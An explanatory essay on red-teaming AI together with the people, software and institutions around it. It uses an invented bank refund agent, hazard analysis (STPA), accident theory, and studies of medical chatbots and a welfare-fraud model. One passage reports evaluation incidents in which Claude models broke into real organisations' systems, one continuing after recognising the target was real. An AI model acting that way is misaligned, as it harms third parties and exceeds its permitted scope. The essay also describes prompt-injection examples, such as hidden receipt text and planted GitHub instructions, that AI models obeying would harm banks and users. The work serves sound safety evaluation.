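# Red-teaming whole sociotechnical systems: testing AI together with the people, software and institutions around it

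## What does it mean to red-team a whole system?

Red teaming means asking a group of people to act as an adversary, or to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, to find weaknesses before they cause harm. Armies used it first. Computer security specialists took it up in the late twentieth century, and AI companies adopted the term in the 2020s for attacks on language models, the programs behind chatbots. In AI, the term usually means only that testers send requests to a model and look for answers it should not give.

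A model in use is one part of a larger system. Other software supplies its inputs and acts on its outputs, staff check some of its decisions, customers learn how to deal with it, and suppliers and regulators set limits on all of them. Red-teaming the whole system means attacking this larger system with the model inside it. The purpose is to find interaction failures, which arise from how the parts affect one another and can occur even when each part meets its own specification.

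### Model, product, deployment, sociotechnical system

Published definitions of the basic terms differ. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between an AI model and an AI system especially unclear. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the structure those numbers fill), while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives content filters as another example. An AI product is a system of this kind that people can use.

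The distinction between model and system can affect who is found guilty. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the output.

A deployment is the product in use in one setting, together with its users, staff, connected software and procedures. A sociotechnical system is any combination of people, organisations, rules and technology that together produce an outcome none of them explains alone. A deployment is a small sociotechnical system within a larger one that includes suppliers, regulators and other firms.

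An invented bank illustrates the differences. The bank uses an AI agent to decide refund claims. An agent is a model with tools and permissions that let it take actions as well as produce text. Customers email their claims, and the agent reads them, decides, and records the refunds in the bank's ledger. The ledger is legacy software, a program several decades old that nobody designed to work with AI. The agent settles claims of up to £500 by itself and sends larger ones to a human approver with a short summary. All of the agent's software runs on an outside cloud company's servers.

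In a model-level evaluation, a tester gives the model a set of made-up claims. The tester checks whether it approves a claim that the bank's rules exclude, and whether it treats the same claim differently when the customer writes poor English. No money moves, no real customer takes part, and the result is typically a score.

The product adds to the model the developers' instructions, the filters, the connection to the mailbox and the permission to pay. Now the tester can try prompt injection, which means placing text in material that the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a line of white type in a scanned receipt might state that a manager has already approved the claim. The tester then checks whether the agent pays. A good score for the bare model does not show whether it will, and *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues more generally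 that tests through a single access layer cannot show an organisation whether the system its users meet behaves the same way.

In a whole-system test, the tester examines the deployed agent together with the approver, the ledger and the office routine around it. She might split a £1,200 claim into three so that no human sees it, or send two hundred large claims on a Friday afternoon to see how closely the approver reads the summaries. She might submit a claim while the ledger is closing its books for the night, to see whether the agent posts the refund twice when it gets no reply. She could also phone the help desk and ask them to raise the £500 limit.

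Attacking systems outside the bank is harder, because the bank cannot by itself authorise anyone to break into its supplier. The tester has to work through hypothetical scenarios instead. In one, the cloud company's servers fail for two days, and three other banks also run their refund agents there. The tester asks who would decide the claims and whether enough staff still know how. In another, customers share wording that gets the refund agent to approve their claims.

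### From Kriegsspiel to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop wargame that the Prussian lieutenant Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son developed in the early nineteenth century. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators imitate attackers on classified systems.

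Security specialists still distinguish a red-team operation from a penetration test, in which the defenders expect the attack. A red team gives them no warning, and it may also talk its way past reception or trick an employee into revealing a password.

A tradition of organised dissent grew up alongside the attacks. After the surprise of the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli intelligence created a unit to argue against whatever view prevailed. The US military set up formal red teams after the attacks of September 11, 2001, partly to guard against groupthink, and a school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question the assumptions in a plan.

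The AI field adopted the term quickly. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. Most exercises since have followed four steps described in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025): gather some critical thinkers, give them access, invite them to elicit bad behaviour, and analyse what they find. Participants elicit bad behaviour mostly by prompting, either by hand or with a program. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds that the practice has no coherent theoretical foundation, only a common aim of covering as much as possible of the "harm surface" of a model or system. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC did not register a project for a technical specification on AI red teaming until April 2025.

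### The complaint that AI red teaming has narrowed

Majumdar and colleagues argue, in effect, that AI red-teaming still involves attacking systems but has dropped the questioning that used to go with it. In their view, AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and pay too little attention to how a model works inside an application, how people use it and what happens as a result of its output. Companies also tend to bring in red teams late, once there is a product to test.

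The remedy that Majumdar and colleagues propose has two levels. Micro-level, or model, red teaming keeps roughly what AI companies already do: look for the limits of a model's abilities, construct unusual cases, and discover risks before release. Macro-level, or system, red teaming covers the system's whole life in seven stages. Applied to the refund agent, the questions come out roughly like this:

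- Inception: does the bank need AI for refunds at all, and what must the agent never do?
- Design: what does the agent do when the ledger gives no answer, and how will customers try to game it?
- Data: which customers are scarce among the past claims from which the model learned, and could someone have planted false ones?
- Development: could a corrupted piece of third-party code alter the agent?
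- Deployment (here the step of going live): if an update fails, can the bank return to the old version and keep paying refunds meanwhile?
- Maintenance: would anyone notice if accuracy slid over a year, or would false alarms drown the signal?
- Retirement: who keeps the old emails and logs, and which other routines had come to depend on the agent?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes validation ("did I build the right system?") from verification ("did I build the system right?"). The inception question belongs to validation, while checking a model against its specification is verification. Majumdar and colleagues want findings about the model to inform work on the wider system, and vice versa. If a model test shows that the agent believes forged receipts, the bank should reconsider the £500 limit. If the approver is overworked, the model's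 testers should concentrate on the claims he is likely to approve without proper checks.

The diagnosis has some independent support. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of practitioners, found that they leave out context, the type of interaction and the particular user when they build red-teaming data. There is less evidence for the remedy. Majumdar and colleagues offer a position and a framework, but report no trial in which macro-level red teaming caught failures that model testing had missed. They concede that methods from computer security may not carry over to AI, whose behaviour is probabilistic, and that much of the tooling has yet to be built. Their claim that red teaming was originally meant for critical thinking is also somewhat selective, since in their own history both Kriegsspiel and the National Security Agency's teams involved playing an enemy. And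 a red team that asks whether the bank needs an agent is doing the work of a risk committee, so calling it a red team adds little unless it is independent of the people who want the project.

### Three layers, and where the tests were

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, reached a similar position through safety engineering. With older methods, developed in industries that handle hazardous materials, engineers examined how each component of a process could fail and treated the combined results as an assessment of the whole. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Weidinger and colleagues argue that this does not work where people and software interact freely. They propose three layers of evaluation, each adding context.

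At the capability layer, evaluators test the AI system and its technical parts, including outputs, training data and filters. At the human interaction layer, they examine what happens when people use the system, including whether users rely on it too much and for whom it works badly. At the systemic impact layer, they examine effects on institutions, the economy and the environment, some of which appear only at scale. In the worked example, misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements. Whether anyone believes those statements depends on who is reading and how the application labels its output. Whether public trust suffers depends on factors such as whether there are institutions that check facts. The layers overlap, and evaluators can work on all of them at once.

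This scheme divides the refund agent slightly differently from the sequence of model, product and deployment. Capability covers both the model alone and the product's filters. The approver falls under human interaction. The ledger fits awkwardly because it is technical but not part of the AI.

The same group at Google DeepMind also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI it knew of up to 10 October 2023. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% were at the capability layer, 9.1% at human interaction and 5.3% at systemic impact. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to December 2023 and more than 200 evaluations, and again found that most centred on the model. These figures are now out of date, and they describe published methods rather than the amount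 of testing that companies did.

Newer counts use different categories, so they cannot show whether the proportions have changed. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, coded 84 papers on the evaluation of AI agents from January 2023 to April 2025. Technical measures such as task success appeared in 83% of the papers, and human-centred measures such as trust or fit with the workflow appeared in 30%. Only 15% had both, and 5% measured anything over time. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Four had a system card (a developer's published account of a product and its testing) for the agent itself, and the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results. The index relies on public information,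 so the companies may well have tested more than they published.

Part of the imbalance may reflect who publishes evaluations. A model's developer can test the model but often does not know where customers will use it, or enough about the application to test the whole system. Partly for this reason, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) left downstream systems out of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, their review of 186 developer reports. Weidinger and Isaac give model developers the main responsibility for capability tests, and look to application developers and public authorities for tests of human interaction. Under this division, testing the refund agent together with its approver falls largely to the bank, and a count of published evaluations would miss the results if the bank did not publish them.

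### Four kinds of test

Testers cannot always attack a real deployment, because some parts are too dangerous to attack, some belong to another company, and some conditions arise only in a crisis. They then simulate part of the deployment, and the main methods differ in which part they simulate. A stress test estimates how a firm or a financial system would fare in a specified severe scenario. A cyber range is an isolated replica of computer networks in which people can practise and measure attacks and defences. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants say what they would do as a scenario unfolds.

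| Test | Real | Simulated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team attack | The target: a working product or organisation, often with staff who have had no warning | The enemy, who has permission and stops at agreed limits | Which goals the attackers reach, and whether and when anyone notices |
| Stress test | The firm's finances and commitments | The shock, and usually the responses to it | Losses, remaining capital or cash, knock-on effects |
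| Range exercise | The attack techniques and the defenders' actions | The networks and the traffic on them | Which attacks succeed, time to detect and recover |
| Tabletop exercise | The participants, their plans and their authority | The events, and every action the participants describe | Decisions, gaps in plans, confusion over who decides |

In a red-team attack on the refund agent, testers would send forged claims to the live mailbox and see how much money came out before someone noticed. In a stress test, the bank would use its actual cash and staffing figures to work out what would happen if claims rose tenfold in a week. On a range, the bank could let the agent post duplicate refunds to a copy of the ledger as often as it liked. In a tabletop exercise, the head of refunds, a lawyer and someone from the cloud company would sit down together and discuss who may switch the agent off.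 If some of them played the fraudsters, with umpires or rules to judge each side's moves, the exercise would become a wargame.

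## How can a deployment fail when every part passes its own test?

Suppose the bank tests the refund agent and its human approver separately before going live (the figures here are invented). The agent approves 2% of a set of fraudulent claims, subject to the human check. The approver misses 10% of the bad approvals in a file the testers made up. Multiplying the two error rates gives 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, so 20 in every 10,000 fraudulent claims should get through.

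Once the agent is live, the approver sees a different kind of mistake. The fraudulent claims the model misses tend to have tidy receipts and plausible stories, and the model attaches a fluent summary to each. The approver catches only 30% of these errors. Since the model misses 2% of fraudulent claims, 1.4% now get through (0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014), or 140 in every 10,000. That is seven times as many as the bank expected, although the model still errs at its tested rate and the approver would still score 90% if he took his original test again.

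The bank had assumed that the two errors were independent, so that whatever led the model to misjudge a claim had no bearing on whether the approver misjudged it too. The probability that both fail is the probability that the model errs multiplied by the probability that the approver misses the error *given that the model made it*. The bank measured the first probability, but for the second it used the approver's score on other people's errors. A larger sample in either test would not have helped. To measure the second probability, testers have to show the approver the model's own mistakes as he would see them at work.

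The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, lists the conditions under which engineers can safely examine parts one by one and combine the results. Each part must operate independently and behave the same alone as in the whole. The parts must not interact indirectly, for example through feedback loops, and it must be possible to examine their interactions two parts at a time. A deployment can break these conditions in several ways.

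### Where interaction failures come from

A deployment can fail when two teams each build their part correctly but on contradictory assumptions. The Mars Polar Lander's software was meant to shut off the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Leveson and Thomas recount that the legs produced false signals as they unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements didn't mention it, and the software engineers had set the program to start early to even out the load on the processor. The program took the false signals for a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

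Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a similar mismatch with its testing partner Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into fictional companies. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access. Because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, the environment did have access, and the models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident with the same partner and the same cause. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on attacking after recognising that its target was real, which the mismatch does not explain.

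Permissions inherited from legacy software cause a different kind of problem. Suppose the bank's ledger has a single account for all automated programs, created decades ago for an overnight job. The account has the right to change any customer's record, which was harmless when the job only ever did one thing. An agent that logs in through this account can now change any record too. The ledger's access controls would still pass their test, because the account has always had those rights.

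Permissions that are safe individually can also cause harm in combination. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. In the paper's own example, which involves no attacker, a calendar agent moves a work meeting that clashes with a medical appointment, then emails colleagues and discloses what the appointment is for. Changing permissions can also be risky. Computer Weekly reported that at Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, a change to database permissions put multiple entries into a file used by a machine-learning model that detects bots. The file grew and spread, and an outage followed.

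Safeguards can fail together if they share a weakness. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with a system for clearing smoke after a battery malfunction. The malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) describe how safeguards could weaken together more gradually around an AI coding agent inside an AI company. One set of policies governs the programmers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring. Staff add exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all loosen control, until a problem that passes one check passes the others too. Carlucci and colleagues also point out that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code tends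 to confirm the stated intention instead of judging the code afresh. The refund approver faces the same problem when he relies on a summary the agent wrote.

Feedback arises when people adapt to a machine and so change the conditions it operates under. The pedals of a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Testing the pedals would not have revealed this. In the refund office, an approver who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations may start to accept them without much thought, a tendency known as automation bias. If the bank then trains the next version of the model on his decisions, the model learns from the errors he let through. Machines can also adapt to one another, for example when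 trading agents all sell because the others are selling.

Finally, a control can work but come too late. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April 2026, and the company found them in late July, within two days of starting to look. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Carlucci and colleagues observe that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing their internal agents' work after a session ends, by which time the code may already be in use. A weekly fraud report may be good enough for a clerk who pays thirty claims a day, but an agent that pays thousands could lose a lot of money before the first report arrives.

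### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies make such accidents inevitable. He developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to his later summary, *Accidents, Normal*, four failures interacted. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them separately. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

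Perrow attributes such accidents to two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see, for instance because the parts share equipment or because instruments give only indirect information. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes if something goes wrong. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so a failure spreads but is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone can stand in for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures can combine in confusing ways and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even though they are rare.

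The refund agent is fairly complex in this sense, because it reads free text from strangers and shares an account with other programs. How tightly coupled it is depends on the bank. If the bank sends refunds at once, an error is hard to reverse, while a 24-hour hold would give staff time to stop a mistaken payment. Perrow prefers changes like this to extra safeguards, because each safeguard adds parts that can interact. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. If a technology could cause a large enough catastrophe and cannot be redesigned, he would abandon it.

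### Can good organisation prevent them?

Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and other advocates of high-reliability theory were more optimistic. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. Perrow thought good management could not easily resolve the conflict between tight coupling and complexity. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time for discussion, but in a complex system operators need to use their own judgement because only they can make sense of unexpected combinations of failures. High-reliability researchers replied that good organisations do both, following the hierarchy in routine periods and deferring to whoever has the expertise when the pressure rises.

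The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, and found the high-reliability account inadequate. Training was often ineffective, organisations failed to learn from accidents, and group interests and the pressure to produce took priority over safety. Sagan also argued that redundancy, the standard engineering remedy, may do more harm than good. This summary of his findings comes from Perrow, who was a party to the dispute.

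It is hard to see what evidence would settle the matter. One side can read a near miss as proof that disaster was close, and the other as proof that the organisation caught the problem in time. Perrow gives no date by which an accident must happen, and a high-reliability theorist can always say that an organisation that had one was not reliable enough. Perrow also concedes that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not system accidents but the avoidable results of serious mistakes, and that ordinary component failures are vastly more frequent than system accidents. For a bank, this concession probably matters more than the theory, since it means that better organisation could prevent most of the accidents the bank is likely to have.

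### Leveson and accidents as a problem of control

Leveson is more concerned with finding the causes of accidents in advance than with whether accidents are inevitable. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), she treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organization's management, acts on a process. It relies on a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state, and uses feedback to keep that model up to date. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, whether or not any component has broken. A controller whose process model is wrong can cause an accident even when it follows its instructions exactly.

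Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators restarting a reactor warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. It did, and gas built up. A protection system then closed automatically to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant discharges waste gas, and this trapped the gas as well. The operators had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat, and it exploded even though every protection device had worked as designed.

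System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is Leveson's procedure for finding such sequences before they happen. It begins by identifying losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders consider unacceptable. With the refund agent, the bank could lose money, customers could go without money they are owed, and private information could leak.

Analysts next identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard is "the bank pays the same claim twice". "The model misreads a receipt" is not a hazard because it names one part and one cause, and analysts who start there will overlook the other ways the bank could pay wrongly. Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the bank must never pay the same claim twice".

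The analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. The head of refunds sets the £500 limit and can suspend the agent, the agent posts refunds to the ledger, and the approver decides the larger claims. The drawing may already reveal a gap, such as nobody telling the approver which of his approvals later proved fraudulent. Without that feedback, he can't correct his view of how reliable the agent is.

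For each control action, the analysts ask what circumstances would make it unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four possibilities and say the list is provably complete.

| Control action | Not given | Given when it should not be | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent posts a refund | A valid claim goes unpaid | The bank pays an excluded claim, or pays a valid one twice | The money leaves before the approver has decided | Does not apply, as a posting has no duration |
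| The head of refunds suspends the agent | Fraudulent payments continue | Customers wait although nothing is wrong | The suspension comes after the money has gone | The agent restarts before anyone has found the fault, or honest customers wait for weeks |

The last step is to write causal scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. The agent might post a refund twice because the ledger, while closing its books, sent no confirmation, and the agent's record showed that the first attempt had failed. A safe action can also fail to have its intended effect, as when the head of refunds suspends the agent in time but payments already in the queue still go out. These scenarios can become new requirements, such as a rule that the ledger rejects a second posting with the same claim number. They can also become test cases, and a red team could try them.

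Leveson cites one careful comparison of STPA with an older method, the hazard and operability study, in which a team asks what would follow if flow, pressure and so on departed from their intended values. Experts who used the older method at a fertiliser plant recommended 436 actions but overlooked a missing valve function that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team that knew nothing of the fire applied STPA to the information available before the plant opened, and anticipated the cause with less than half the people and in less than half the time. This is encouraging, but it concerns one plant, and Leveson, who developed STPA, acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist.

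### What STPA has found in systems with AI

In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (2025), Foote, McClatchy and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital studied a highly automated system that draws up a new radiation plan from a scan taken at each treatment session. The system had to exchange information with several other vendors' software. The team identified 119 control actions and 496 ways they could be unsafe. Most of these came from interactions between staff and the system rather than system failures. The most common causes they listed were distraction or accidental omission, rushing, and poor training. Many of the unsafe actions involved transferring information between programs.

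The hospital responded with new credentials for staff, a team meeting before each treatment and a review after it. In more than 600 treatment sessions, staff observed no unsafe action that the analysis had missed. However, the team kept revising the analysis during the first year of treatment, which weakens this result and also prevented Foote and colleagues from measuring how much the new steps reduced errors.

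*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) covers doctors who use AI to help with diagnosis. Its hazards include relying on the AI too much, distrusting it too much, and misunderstanding its explanations. The study excluded faults in the data and the algorithm from the start, so it cannot show whether interaction problems matter more than those faults. It also uses "hazard" differently from the handbook, which would class a doctor's over-reliance as a possible cause and reserve "hazard" for the resulting state of the system.

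Carlucci and colleagues examined the coding agent with STPA and two related methods, using public documents from AI companies. One STPA finding was that staff could order the agent's shutdown correctly but too late, because the company's decision procedure was too slow. A companion analysis of published safety frameworks found a named role with authority to expand a deployment before an audit, but no named role with authority to scale it back. Companies may well have someone with that authority and not say so.

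*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a program that itself uses a language model to perform hazard analysis. It lists hazards such as model calls that nobody logs, documents that mix the output of different model versions, and a report emailed while errors remain unresolved. Doshi and colleagues used an adapted form of STPA to derive rules for their calendar agent. One rule is that no email may contain details private to someone other than its recipient. In a formal model of the agent, an automated checker quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. The checker explored only sequences of limited length, and the researchers had not yet built software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

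Researchers have had to adapt the method for AI. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets its steps for systems whose behaviour comes from trial-and-error training, because such systems do not correspond neatly to engineered components. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, offer prompts to help analysts identify causes specific to AI. They stress that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

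An STPA study lists things that could go wrong, and different analysts would produce different lists. Carlucci and colleagues say this about their own work, and add that they have not confirmed that any of their scenarios occurs in practice. The method also ignores likelihood by design and assumes that existing safeguards may not work. This helps analysts avoid complacency, but can leave them with hundreds of items. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the items by the losses they could cause, which puts the gravest first but does not show which are likely. Foote and colleagues also screened theirs by how easily existing checks would detect each problem, which cut the list from 496 items to 239.

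### Is "emergent" a name for faults that nobody looked for?

Leveson and other systems theorists call failures of interaction emergent. A sceptic may answer that this is a grand word for ordinary negligence. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary on an aviation accident, notes that the interface between two parts can count as a part. On this view the Mars lander did have a faulty part, the specification of what the leg sensors would send to the software. Moerdijk also looks like ordinary negligence. The catalyst's composition had changed since the tests that showed it to be safe, nobody repeated them, and similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell installations.

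The objection is right about many cases, and Leveson's definition allows for it. She calls a property emergent if it arises from the way parts interact, so an emergent property need not be mysterious or unpredictable. Carlucci and colleagues were similarly sceptical of their own results, and dropped one candidate because it was a matter of standard software quality management.

But even if the interface counts as a part, testing the agent and the ledger separately is not enough. Somebody still has to plan a test of the interface, and when different teams own the agent and the ledger, it is easy for neither to do so. The duplicate refund is the simpler problem to catch, since an engineer could probably find it in an afternoon by cutting the connection halfway through a posting. The approver's mistakes are harder to catch. Testers can discover before launch that he misses the model's persuasive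 errors, provided they show him real ones. But if he also grows careless after six months of good recommendations, no test on the first day will reveal that.

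## Do tests of the model alone miss failures in use?

To answer this question, researchers have to measure the same AI both by itself and with the people or software it will work with. Few have done so, and their studies come from different fields and use different measures, so the results can't be combined into a single rate of missed failures. The studies can still show whether the two measurements disagree, and in which direction.

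### Medical advice that gets lost on the way to the user

The clearest comparison is a University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

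The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also tested the models alone by giving them the full scenarios.

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. These users did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for their users. On this measure, users did about as well as the control group.

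| Model | Right action, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned while talking to a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The last column shows that information went missing in two places. A relevant condition came up in only about two-thirds of the conversations, and many users who had seen one left it out of their final answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The models were also inconsistent: when two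 users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Testing the models alone did give some warning, because a model that recommends the wrong course of action 44% of the time is a poor guide even if its user follows it perfectly. The test failed badly on naming conditions, where a score near 95% gave no warning of the failures in use. It was also unreliable for choosing between models. Command R+ scored lowest at naming conditions when tested alone but highest in conversation with users, although the differences in conversation were small enough to be due to chance.

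More elaborate tests without people also failed to predict how well people would do with the models. The researchers tested the models on 236 relevant questions from a medical examination, and model scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to scores below 20% for human users. They also had a language model play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, which is closer to the human result than the 94.9% for the models alone, but still far too high. Simulated patients also did well in different scenarios than people did, so the simulation could not show where people would have trouble.

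The model-level test may have set the wrong task, as *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues. The paper describes a "preformulation gap" between a tidy written case and what a patient actually says. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a classic study the paper cites, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients. A test that gives the model a complete history therefore skips much of the diagnostic work. Developers could instead test whether the model asks for missing information, which would still be a test of the model. Results with the simulated patients suggest that this would remove only part of the gap.

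The participants were also not ill. They were paid £2.25 and were reading about someone else's symptoms, and a frightened person might describe symptoms more carefully or less carefully than they did.

### Newer models, and the same model in a different product

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now several generations old. Newer models may be better at asking questions and at explaining which possibility matters most. Direct evidence on this is scarce, partly because trials are slow. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), an analysis of 11,628 reports, found that the models evaluated in randomised trials were a median of 21 months old.

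Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China completed a larger trial of the same question in July 2025, with 6,360 people enrolled. According to Veeva's listing of the trial, participants used either DeepSeek, a Chinese model, or a search engine, and the researchers planned to compare them with the model alone and with doctors. The registration does not include the findings.

Other researchers have kept the model the same and changed what surrounds it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 US adults preparing for a medical appointment. Some talked to an agent that followed a set workflow: it gathered background, provided information and drew up a list of questions for the doctor. Others talked to a chatbot built on the same model with minimal instructions. The structured agent's rate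 of alignment with the patient's health context was 98.9%, which was 8.5% higher than the chatbot's. A test of the model alone would have given both the same score. However, Google was evaluating its own agent, and the study left effects on the appointment and on patients' health to later research.

The way an organisation introduces a tool can matter too. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

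These gains came after Penda changed the rollout. At first, about 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red signal still showing, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. Penda then had colleagues coach the clinicians, tracked how they responded to warnings, and rewarded good use. The share fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. If Penda had stopped after the first few weeks, it might have concluded that the tool did not work.

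Penda did not randomly assign clinics to different kinds of rollout, so other changes over those weeks may account for some of the improvement. Clinicians may also have learned to avoid red signals without giving better care, since the tool itself generates those signals. The independent doctors' ratings are better evidence that care improved, although the study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards.

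### Conditions that the test left out

Amsterdam tried to build a fair algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, but abandoned it after a pilot on real applications. The system, Smart Check, used 15 data points to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. According to a summary of press investigations on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, the city found bias in testing and revised the model, but some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot. Before the pilot ended, the city had stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than a staff member at identifying which applications deserved investigation.

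According to the Pulitzer Center, Amsterdam found in the pilot that the system was neither fair nor effective enough. This is a stronger case than most because the city had tried hard to test its model. Rotterdam told reporters at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, that it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

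It is less clear that Smart Check suffered an interaction failure. The developers trained it on historical data, and correcting a bias in old cases does not guarantee fairness among new applicants, who may differ from the old ones. Better data might have exposed the problem with the same tests. The claim in the register was also weaker than it may sound, because a model can be fairer than current practice and still be unfair. Whatever the cause, the city learned of the problem by running the model on live applications.

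Outsiders had trouble checking even that. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European data protection law barred the city from sharing real applicants' scores, so the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the data and returned aggregate results.

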